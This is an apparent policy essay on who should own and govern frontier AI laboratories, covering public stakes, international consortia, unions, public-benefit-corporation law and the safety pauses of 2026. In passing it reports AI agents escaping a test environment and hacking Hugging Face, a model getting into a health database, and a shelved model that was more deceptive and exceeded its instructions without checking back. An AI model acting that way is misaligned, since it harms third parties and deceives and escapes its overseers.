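Military use is the most serious of these worries. Google's agreement with the Pentagon, like those that other AI companies signed in spring 2026, gave the company no right to veto the military's decisions, according to Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous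 weapons. In that dispute, a company with no public mandate wanted tighter limits than an elected government did, and a government that owned the laboratory would not have needed the company's consent.

A government that owns AI is more accountable to the public than a private board is, because voters can remove the government every few years. But they also vote on taxes, schools and immigration, so a government could mishandle AI and still win. People in other countries get no vote at all.

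### Half of every large American AI company

Sanders's bill would give a public fund half the stock of any American company with at least $200m a year in AI sales. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, seven commissioners would manage the shares. The president would nominate them from a list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. One would be an expert in AI safety, another would represent labour, and no more than four could belong to the same party.

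Existing shareholders would bear the cost, because the government would take the stock as a one-time tax. "We're not buying it. We're getting it," Sanders said, according to Fortune (2026).

The commission would use its votes to block harmful decisions. It could also appoint directors to each company's board, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute. Shareholders rarely vote on individual products, so the commission's power to stop a launch would depend largely on these directors. If they held half the seats, they could block any launch that needed the board's approval by forcing a tie.

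Companies would hand over equity in proportion to their outstanding shares, which seems to mean half of each class. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through a single share, so the transfer would need a way to divide that share.

The payments to the public could also weaken the public's control. The fund must distribute 5% of its value each year, or about $350bn if it holds the $7tn of stock that Sanders estimates. AI companies pay few dividends, so the fund would probably have to sell shares. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years, unless new shares replaced those it sold.

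Google would have 90 days to separate its AI business from everything else. DeepMind's founders had spent about six years asking for less separation than this. But Gemini is now built into many of Google's products, so it would be hard to decide which engineers and computers belonged to which company.

CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Some Democrats dislike it too. Senator John Fetterman thought it sounded "communist", according to Chalfant (2026) in *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms*. Sam Altman told Sanders that he supports public equity in AI companies but not a 50% stake, as Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*. They also note that the Trump administration acquired 10% of the chipmaker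 Intel in 2025. Intel said then that the government would have no seat on its board, so a state can own part of a technology company without controlling it.

### Buying DeepMind from Alphabet

A government might prefer to buy one whole laboratory. Google DeepMind has no shares of its own, so a valuer would have to look at its competitors. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25tn in November 2026, and Anthropic's offering price implied about $1.4tn. DeepMind would probably cost a similar amount, say $1tn. That is about a seventh of the American federal government's annual spending and more than half of the British government's. Alphabet would also want compensation for the damage to its other products that rely on Gemini.

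Britain might try to pay less. When it nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, Parliament told the valuer to assume that the bank had no state support, and the shareholders received nothing. They complained to the European Court of Human Rights and lost. That precedent applies much less well to a successful laboratory, and seizing DeepMind cheaply would frighten investors in other British companies. Britain could also take only what is within its jurisdiction, and DeepMind's new head and many of Google's engineers work in California.

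The United States could take control of more of Google, but its constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Sanders would avoid paying compensation by calling the transfer a tax, but the companies would probably challenge that in court. A president could not easily act alone either. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills without Congress's approval.

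A takeover could leave the public knowing less. Alphabet has to tell its shareholders about serious risks to the business, whereas a government could classify a laboratory's test results as military secrets. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Truman did not know about it as vice president. Voters cannot judge safety decisions they never hear about. Google would also keep some secrets, because its remaining engineers know how Gemini works.

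A government that bought the company could not force its researchers to stay. In Britain their contracts would normally pass to the new owner, but they could resign, and the state could not pay them in Google shares. If 1,200 people in London each needed another $2m a year to stay, the extra pay would come to $2.4bn a year. That is small compared with a purchase price of $1tn, but a minister would find it very hard to defend while nurses were asking for a pay rise.

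The Sanders bill would cause a different problem with pay by doubling what share-based pay costs a company's other shareholders. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that a company issuing new shares, including shares for its staff, would have to give half of them to the government. To pay a researcher $1m in new stock, it would therefore have to issue $2m. Rivals abroad would not face this rule.

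### A laboratory run by several governments

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single international laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban anyone else from training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. By outside estimates, OpenAI had already used roughly 20 times as many to train GPT-4, which it released that year. Cloud companies would refuse jobs above the limit, and members would withhold AI chips from countries that did not join.

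MAGIC would first try to build systems that were provably safe and no more capable than existing ones. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more powerful; otherwise, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Requiring builders to prove safety before continuing is much stricter than any rule a company has accepted.

Member states would pay for MAGIC, but Hausenloy and colleagues give no formula for their contributions or votes. CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote and sets contributions largely by national income. Intelsat, a consortium that countries formed in the 1960s to run communications satellites, gave more votes to those that invested more and used the system more. Small countries could together outvote the United States and China on a launch under CERN's rule, while Intelsat's would give the most votes to the countries that had invested most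 in it.

*Taking control* (2023) presents MAGIC as a way for the world to oversee dangerous AI democratically. The oversight would be rather distant, since citizens, at least in democracies, would elect governments that send delegates to supervise a secret facility. Its scientists could go to prison for disclosing what they knew. They would also sign agreements not to do similar work elsewhere, which would restrict departing staff more than a company could.

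The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* makes a less drastic proposal, for a European laboratory for trustworthy AI. The laboratory would initially belong to the EU, its close neighbours and partners such as Britain and Canada. A board of member countries would have the final say. Two boards of independent experts would advise it, one on the mission and the other on scaling and deployment. If the experts thought a system was unsafe, they would have to persuade the governments to stop it.

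The laboratory would cost €30–35bn over its first three years, with money from the EU, member countries and private partners. That is at most about $13bn a year, or a tenth of what Mallaby estimates OpenAI needs on average. The laboratory would also earn money by licensing technology and renting out computers, so its managers would have some commercial reasons to launch.

So far, the European Commission has announced a smaller project, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). The Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designs it properly. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the research centre Europe needs.

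### A public model beside private ones

Switzerland has built a public AI model, Apertus, without taking over a company. Its two federal technology universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and its national supercomputing centre released the model in September 2025. They published its weights, training code and details of the training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. Swiss taxpayers fund the institutions, and a board appointed by the federal government oversees the universities. Voters therefore influence Apertus indirectly, much as they influence a state university's research.

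Apertus mainly helps with access. A Swiss hospital can run it on its own computers and inspect how it works, without depending on an American company. Its makers can refuse to release a dangerous successor, but they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A public model can also give people who dislike OpenAI an alternative, but its makers have no power over what OpenAI or anyone else releases.

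Public computing centres have far fewer resources than the leading AI companies. In early 2025 the Centre for Future Generations calculated that €400m, the EU's limit on computing investment for each of its "AI factories", would buy about 5,000 leading Nvidia chips. OpenAI and others were building clusters of more than 100,000. Researchers can do useful safety work with 5,000 chips, but they cannot build the largest models.

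### Members in place of shareholders

The best-developed plan for worker control of large companies is Swedish. In the 1970s Rudolf Meidner, an economist at Sweden's main trade union confederation, proposed that companies issue new shares each year worth a fifth of their profits to funds run by the unions. This would dilute existing shareholders' stakes. If a company earned 10% a year on its capital and reinvested everything, the funds would receive about 1.8% of the company each year and own half of it after nearly 40 years. They could then choose the directors and order them to stop a launch.

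Meidner's plan, which ties the shares a company issues to its profits, fits profitable manufacturers better than AI laboratories. OpenAI was still making a loss in 2026, so under the plan it would have issued no shares to its workers. Sweden introduced a much weaker version in the 1980s and abolished it within a decade.

A cooperative owned by its users could start without waiting for profits. Each member would have one vote regardless of how much they invested, which would prevent a rich investor from taking over but also give such investors little reason to join. Mallaby estimates that OpenAI needs an average of $132bn a year. To cover that, 100 million members would each have to pay $1,320 a year until the company broke even.

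Data contributors are harder to organise, because a large model learns from almost everyone who has written anything online. Smaller groups have managed it, such as MIDATA, a health-data cooperative that Swiss researchers founded in 2015 to let members decide which studies used their records. Members can keep their records out of the next study, but it is hard to remove one person's writing from a trained language model. Control over data may therefore give contributors bargaining power before training but very little at launch.

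### Would the new owners stop a profitable launch?

In the launch example, launching brings a $20bn gain but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of $100tn of harm, including the loss of the $2tn company. Whether the gain justifies the risk depends on who owns the company. The example assumes that the testers have called the system unsafe, and that the owners believe them but count only their own money. In the table, Americans suffer a quarter of the harm outside the company, Britons 3%, a billion users 12% and the citizens of a large consortium 80%.

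| Who owns the laboratory | Gain | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 employees | $20bn | $2bn | Launch |
| The British public | $20bn | $5bn | Launch |
| A billion users | $20bn | $14bn | Launch |
| The American public | $20bn | $27bn | No launch |
| A consortium of states | $20bn | $80bn | No launch |

Democratic ownership does not help much if most of the victims live elsewhere. Voters would refuse this launch only if they bore more than about a fifth of the harm.

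The result changes if the catastrophe would kill everyone and each person still counts her own risk of dying as a $10,000 loss. Each Briton would gain about $290 from the launch and each user $20, so both groups would now vote against it. Each of the 5,000 employees would gain $4m and still vote for it. Almost any large electorate is therefore safer than a small group of owners when the risk is existential, provided that voters hear the testers' warning and believe it. Employees may understand the warning best, but they would have the most money at stake.

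### When a rival moves ahead

Sanders's commission would have an unusual advantage if a rival moved ahead. It would own half of every large American AI company, so it could try to slow them all down together. Doing so might conflict with its duty to promote fair competition, and it would have no votes in a Chinese company. Bostrom expects rival powers to have more reason to build their own AI if the United States nationalises the technology than if it lets them buy shares.

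MAGIC would ban its rivals. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safer designs would be slower to develop and less capable, so the consortium would struggle to catch up with a rival that broke the ban in secret. The ban would therefore depend on finding the rival's chips. The European laboratory would have no such ban to protect it, so it would face the same pressure to hurry as a private company. Apertus would face little of this pressure because its makers are not trying to lead. A users' cooperative could develop AI more slowly as long as its members stayed loyal, but many people use an AI service only because it works well.

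### Bostrom's open global investment

Bostrom would keep the shareholder company and let far more people own it. People and governments anywhere could buy shares in one or more AGI companies, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government, probably the United States, would still regulate the companies and could block unsafe products. It would promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or make foreign investors sell.

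Bostrom gives three main reasons for this model. Property law already exists and people are used to obeying it, whereas a new international body would be untested. Investors in many countries would have something to lose if a government seized or sabotaged the company. The plan is also realistic because it requires relatively little of the people who now hold power. In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom called the model "basically the status quo" and said he did not hold it with great conviction.

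One objection to open investment is that wealthier people would have more votes. Bostrom replies that ownership would still be slightly less unequal than if all Americans owned a national laboratory equally and nobody else owned any of it. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone holds the same amount, to 1, where one person holds everything. He estimates it at 0.90–0.92 for the world's shares. For the national laboratory it would be 0.96, because 95.8% of the world would own nothing. Charities and governments could also buy shares for people who cannot afford them.

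But this comparison reveals little about who would win a vote. The richest 1% own almost half the world's wealth and probably a larger part of its shares, so they could often decide the outcome by voting together. Bostrom's sample company would make this worse, since some shares have one vote and others 1,000. If its founders owned 1% of the company in shares with 1,000 votes and the public owned the rest in ordinary ones, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread. Anthropic's listing, by contrast, let the public buy shares while the founders kept control.

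Wide ownership could still make a company more careful, as long as the shares carry votes, because diversified investors have other wealth to lose. In the launch example, each dollar in the company gains about 0.9 cents on average and each dollar at risk elsewhere loses 0.1 cents, so an investor with more than nine dollars at risk elsewhere for every dollar in the company would vote against the launch. Many pension savers would be well above that ratio, but a founder with most of her fortune in the company would be below it.

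These companies would face the same pressure from a rival's progress as today's companies do. Bostrom leaves open whether there would be several competitors or one favoured company with a large lead, which could pause more safely. He also suggests a switch that would shut down data centres unless enough countries kept sending a coded signal. He means it to protect foreign investors from confiscation, but the same countries could use it to stop a dangerous system.

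### A union at DeepMind

Employees can seek a say without owning anything, which is the mildest change because the parent company keeps every vote. In spring 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at Google DeepMind in London backed a bid for union recognition. They wanted Google to stop Israel and the American military from using its AI, and to restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance. They also wanted an independent ethics body and a personal right to refuse work on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Only union members voted, so the result does not show how many of DeepMind's other staff agreed.

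Earlier protests had mixed results. Google left Project Maven in 2019 after employees objected, but in 2024 it fired 28 people who had protested against a cloud contract with Israel. In *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), one DeepMind developer told The National that management had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each. The developer suggested a "research strike", in which staff would stop improving Gemini.

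After Google declined to recognise them voluntarily, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, which handles such disputes in Britain. In Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report, a union official calls the earlier talks "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith. On 1 December, in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) expected a ballot soon among 1,200 London employees, which the unions could win with a simple majority of votes cast.

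A win would oblige Google to negotiate, but Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions. Those matters might include a right to refuse certain projects, but probably not a ban on military sales, and a strike called only to stop such sales could be unlawful. By December the campaign had secured meetings and a ballot was probable, but Google's contracts had not changed. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had resigned over those contracts in October.

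If DeepMind's testers called a profitable model unsafe, a union could publicize the dispute and support anyone who refused to work on the model, but it could not order Google to cancel the launch. A strike might help a rival get ahead, unless the rival's staff also went on strike.

### Pacing the Frontier

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, tried to reach all the laboratories at once. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

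MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that employees of frontier US AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause or for seats on their companies' boards.

OpenAI supported the letter. In a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company accepted that the world might one day need to slow AI down and said it hoped to contribute to government-led work. It did not say when, or at what level of danger, it would stop. Some signatories were senior enough to argue for a slowdown inside their own laboratories, but none could make a competitor slow down.

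## Whether a legal structure can bind the people who run a company

Demis Hassabis drew a blunt lesson from the failed talks with Google. Mallaby quotes him as concluding that safety "isn't about governance structures". For years Hassabis had sought what he calls trustless governance, meaning rules that would secure safe conduct whoever was in charge and whatever they intended. His argument against it has three premises and a conclusion:

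1. A board may fail in a crisis.
2. Rules written years ahead draw lines in the wrong places.
3. Bargaining over rules that assume bad faith destroys trust.
4. So a trusted person can do more for safety from inside the company.

If he is right, the trust at Anthropic and the nonprofit at OpenAI matter much less than the character of the people who run the two companies.

### Boards, rules and trust

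A board that sometimes fails can still be useful if it catches some of the chief executive's mistakes. OpenAI's board failed in a crisis in 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within five days. But suppose 10 of every 100 proposed launches are dangerous, and a careful chief executive stops seven of them. A poor board might catch only one of the other three and needlessly delay two safe launches. It would be worth having if a dangerous launch does more harm than two delays. This assumes that the board can spot what the chief executive misses, which is hard if all its information comes from the chief executive's staff.

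OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides recent evidence on rules written in advance. It tracks three dangerous capabilities: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in any of them, OpenAI must halt its development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the document, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching those levels.

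The old rules had still been of some use. Earlier that month, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, a threshold set years earlier. It slowed Astra's development, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The framework worked less well as a guide to other dangers. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. It extended the monitoring after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

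Hassabis's point about rules is therefore partly right, but it is not an argument against boards. In Oliver Hart's theory, it matters who has the right to decide because rules have gaps. Hassabis would leave the decisions that rules don't cover to a trusted executive, but that arrangement is also a governance structure, and somebody has to appoint the executive.

The claim that trustless rules damage trust is harder to test. DeepMind and Google bargained for years and ended up further apart, but the talks may have only exposed an existing conflict. Anthropic's founders had no parent company to bargain with, and investors who disliked the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could put their money elsewhere. Trustless rules may do less damage to trust when founders adopt them before anyone else has the power to block them.

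### When the trusted person leaves

Influence from within is hard to judge because its successes may be private. Hassabis ran DeepMind for sixteen years and may have talked Google out of decisions that outsiders never heard about. The public record is less encouraging, since Google dropped its pledge on weapons while he ran DeepMind, and he signed the announcement.

When Hassabis gave up the post in August 2026, Google chose Koray Kavukcuoglu to succeed him. Kavukcuoglu may be just as careful, but he doesn't inherit Hassabis's reputation, the staff's personal loyalty to Hassabis or any private understanding Hassabis had with Google's leaders. A contract would still have bound Google after the change.

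If a trusted person has a 10% chance of leaving each year, the chance that she is still there after ten years is about 35%. Her influence may also depend on a sympathetic superior, as Hassabis's did on Larry Page. If the superior has the same chance of leaving, the chance that both are still there after ten years is about 12%. Either could also stay but change their mind.

In July Hassabis proposed an American watchdog for the whole industry, so he still sees some use in formal rules. His scepticism seems to apply mainly to rules that one company adopts for itself.

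### Suing a public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), so anyone who serves as a director of either company has a duty to the public. The duty comes from state company law, in the part of the Delaware Code titled *Public Benefit Corporations*.

The code requires directors to balance profit, the public purpose and the interests of the people affected, but does not specify how much weight each should get. Directors satisfy this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve it. A board that approved the launch in the example at the start might fail this test. But if a credible expert had estimated the risk to be ten times lower, a sensible director could vote for the launch.

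Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in decisions on the balance, unless it would do so in an ordinary company. A founder with $20bn of Anthropic stock can therefore usually vote on whether a profitable launch is too dangerous. If directors without a conflict get the balance wrong, the mistake does not legally count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the company's charter provides that it does. Where it does not, the charter can exempt them from paying damages, so a successful plaintiff might get only a court order.

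Only stockholders can bring such a case, and together they must own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need only $2m of shares when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offering price, 2% of the company was worth about $28bn. By listing, Anthropic lowered the threshold to $2m, or roughly 24,000 shares. OpenAI is not listed, so at its November valuation plaintiffs would need about $25bn of stock. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft own that much, but most investors who worry about safety do not.

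A campaign group could buy $2m of Anthropic's shares to sue, but if it sued on the company's behalf, it could normally challenge only decisions made after it bought the shares. Stockholders could also use the same duty to argue that directors had sacrificed too much profit, so making it easier to sue would not necessarily make the company more careful.

Members of the public cannot enforce the balance. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to people merely because they would gain from the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects them. Someone injured by a launch could still claim damages under ordinary law, but in a catastrophe that would be too late. The company must report on its public benefit only to stockholders and every two years, unless its charter or bylaws require more.

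OpenAI's critics could appeal to two attorneys general because a charity controlled the company, as Fortune (2025) reported. If no charity controls a public benefit corporation (PBC), an attorney general has no charitable purpose to protect.

### How xAI dropped its public purpose

A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC). Delaware used to require holders of two-thirds of the company's voting shares to approve this. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) has a section on the votes required for certain charter changes and mergers, but *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) does not, because Delaware repealed the special requirement. Now the board normally has to propose the change and holders of a majority of the voting shares have to approve it, though a company's charter can require more.

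Anthropic's founders could supply that majority, since they have about 61% of the general vote. They would still need a proposal from the board, and the trust elects most of the directors. OpenAI cannot change its mission without the nonprofit's written approval. At both companies, the body that appoints the directors protects the public purpose better than the PBC form does.

Elon Musk's xAI had no such protection. It was a Nevada benefit corporation rather than a Delaware PBC, and according to The Decoder, Nevada required a yearly public report on its impact, with an outside assessment. In August 2025, CNBC reported from state records that xAI had ended this status by 9 May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI and accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

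xAI did not publicise the change. A year later, in May 2025, Fortune still named xAI alongside Anthropic among the companies that had chosen the form. Hardly anyone can object to losing a legal protection if they don't know it has gone. The case does not show that xAI became less careful as a result, because the duty may have had little influence on its decisions in the first place.

### Rules that are hard to change

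xAI's founders could have made the status harder to drop, but a company that entrenches its rules also entrenches its mistakes. Suppose that nine people vote on whether to change a safety rule, each deciding independently. If the rule has become harmful, each has an 80% chance of voting to change it. If it is still useful, each has a 40% chance of voting to drop it in calm times and a 70% chance when a rival has pulled ahead.

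| Votes needed | Chance of changing a harmful rule | Chance of dropping a useful rule, calm times | Chance of dropping a useful rule, rival ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 98% | 27% | 90% |
| 7 of 9 | 74% | 2.5% | 46% |
| 9 of 9 | 13% | 0.03% | 4% |

Requiring seven votes works well in calm times but fails almost half the time when everyone feels the same pressure. Requiring unanimity still works under that pressure, but it leaves the company with a harmful rule 87% of the time.

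Anthropic's original failsafe and OpenAI's freedom to rewrite its framework both put correcting mistakes ahead of keeping promises. OpenAI's halt at the Critical level shows that such a promise may bind a company very little. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so OpenAI decides when to resume work it wants to continue. By 18 August, some Astra training had met its new security requirements and was going ahead, while many other tasks remained on hold.

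A company could make its rules easy to tighten and hard to loosen. That would help with a simple limit, such as a minimum testing period, but many changes tighten the rules in some ways and loosen them in others. Replacing a fixed limit on what a model may do with continuous monitoring could make the company safer or more reckless, and the people voting might honestly disagree about which it would do.

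Requiring companies to publish their rules partly solves this problem. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any important change within 30 days. This lets them correct bad rules while preventing them from quietly dropping good ones. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code, and noted that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. The company remains free to abandon those extra practices. The maximum fine under the California law is $1m per violation, which would hardly deter a company from a launch worth $20bn.

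### A century of foundation ownership

Some companies have had entrenched owners for generations. Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Bosch are each owned by an industrial foundation, a nonprofit that controls an ordinary business, usually because the founder gave it the shares. At Bosch, a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the capital but no votes, while a separate trust company has nearly all the votes and almost no claim on the profits. Anthropic's trust separates votes from profits in much the same way.

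*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies under different kinds of owner. The study used Denmark because it has enough foundation-owned companies for statistical analysis. The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than the others.

Their explanation is relevant to Hassabis's worry about trust. Family owners can sell when the next generation wants cash, but a foundation's charter commits it to keeping the company, and nobody can demand dividends for personal gain. Employees may be more loyal if they believe the owner will keep its promises. On this view, a binding rule can create trust, at least when the founder adopts it voluntarily.

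Steen Thomsen, who led Copenhagen Business School's research project, gave a more dramatic figure in the school's *Industrial foundations live forever*, saying that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies. The project involved 12 researchers and 15 papers, and nine industrial foundations helped fund it under an agreement that guaranteed the researchers' freedom. Founders often create a foundation after a company has succeeded, while many ordinary companies fail young, so comparing the two groups could exaggerate the effect of foundation ownership.

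The results on returns are less striking. Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that foundation-owned companies on the Danish stock market performed no worse than others. A later study by Thomsen and David Schröder counted a company as foundation-owned if a foundation was its largest owner and had at least 10% of the votes, according to Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2022), a business school's summary of a talk. An owner with 10% of the votes may have little control, so that study's averages are weak evidence about foundations with a secure majority.

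Thomsen and Henry Hansmann also found that Danish companies did better when the foundation kept some distance from the managers, for instance by having different people on the two boards. At OpenAI, by contrast, most of the nonprofit's directors may also sit on the company's board.

A company can last a long time without behaving safely. Bosch has a patient owner, but German prosecutors fined it €90m in 2019 for failures of supervision in the diesel emissions scandal. Industrial foundations also aim mainly to preserve their companies, whereas an AI laboratory's safety body may have to accept the company's ruin to avoid a catastrophe. A charter that puts the company's survival first would discourage that.

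These companies also grew slowly enough to fund themselves mostly from their own profits. Carlsberg's foundation once had to hold at least 51% of the company's shares, but in 2007 it changed its charter to allow a smaller stake, as long as it kept a majority of the votes. That let Carlsberg raise money for a large acquisition. A frontier laboratory needs much more outside money, so it would face this pressure all the time.

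Even a patient owner can push for speed when its company falls behind a competitor. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, its foundation demanded a faster and larger overhaul of the board than the directors would accept. The chair and six other directors left. The foundation used its voting control to speed the company up. Thomsen himself cautions, in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, that this kind of ownership requires exceptional leadership and robust governance.

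### Who ordered the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026, which is what their structures should make possible. If a trustee or an independent committee had forced a reluctant management to stop, it would be good evidence against Hassabis. What the companies have said publicly points mostly to managers:

| Decision | Who explained it | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra, 7 August | The company | Its framework's Critical level |
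| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, announced 18 August | The company and Altman | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments, announced 31 August | The company | Security and alignment |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Its head of safety systems | Poor results in safety tests |

The August pause at OpenAI affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the decisions only to "we". It also says that the company had put its largest planned training run on hold, which it restarted on 28 August. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman presented the pause as part of OpenAI's commitment to step in when its models'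 abilities outpace its safety work.

Under the framework, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. The committee has had the authority to delay launches since 2024 (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*). Managers could therefore have ordered all of OpenAI's pauses without a committee vote.

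Some smaller pauses don't need a senior manager's approval. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity. This is close to trustless governance on a small scale, because the default is to stop and the staff on duty need nobody's permission. However, OpenAI wrote the rule and could withdraw it.

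Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the clearest sacrifice. The model was due in October, and OpenAI gave it up the day before its annual developers' conference. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to exceed its instructions without checking back. Neither fault is among the three capabilities the framework tracks, so somebody at OpenAI probably had to use judgement.

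Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. She did not say who had made the decision. Her team may have recommended shelving the model and Altman agreed, or the committee may have made clear that it would refuse a release. A committee with a veto can influence managers without voting, and outsiders would see the same announcement in either case.

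The decision may also have been a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than it seems. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and it expected to release others soon. It was also short of computing power, so another demanding model would have been harder to supply. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

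Public pressure was strong by then. Siddiqui describes resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers, and Rai mentions that an experimental OpenAI model had got into an Australian health system's database. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said a regulator had ordered its pauses, but managers who expected stricter laws or angry customers had reasons to act before anyone forced them to.

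Shelving a release also does not settle what happens inside the company. Jain said that development has to be safe internally too, but that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The Hugging Face attack came from models being tested, so a model that customers never receive can still do harm.

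Even less is publicly known about Anthropic's pause, including whether its trustees asked for it, approved it or heard about it afterwards. The events of 2026 fit Hassabis's view that good people matter most, but also the view that managers behave better when a board could overrule them.

### If rivals carry on

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* illustrates the usual objection to a voluntary pause, which is that competitors may speed up when one company slows down. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance that at least one does so is about 9.6%. If one laboratory stops, that chance falls to 8.6%. But if its customers and researchers move to the other nine, and the risk at each of those rises to just over 1.1%, the whole benefit disappears.

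A pause by the leader could help more than this, because the most capable model may carry the most risk and rivals may be copying it. The pause could help less if the next laboratory is only a few weeks behind. In either case, a structure that binds one company perfectly has no effect on the others.

Anthropic accepts much of this objection. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. Altman discussed a coordinated pause with OpenAI's staff in September, but Siddiqui noted that competitors might struggle to agree on one. Competition law could also make such an agreement risky unless a government approved it.

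Restraint can still spread between companies when it requires little sacrifice. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the company and check its safety, without waiting for anyone else to agree. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company had to give up a product or fall behind to keep the promise, and a laboratory that refused would have had to explain why.

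More demanding promises have not spread in the same way. Anthropic's earlier promise to pause unilaterally did not bind its competitors, and the company has since dropped it. The evaluators could make a demanding agreement easier to reach by giving each company better evidence of whether the others were keeping to it. They could also find out who decides on a pause, if they are allowed to attend the meetings and publish what they learn. Otherwise, they will be in much the same position as DeepMind Health's reviewers, who had broad access but no power to stop anything.
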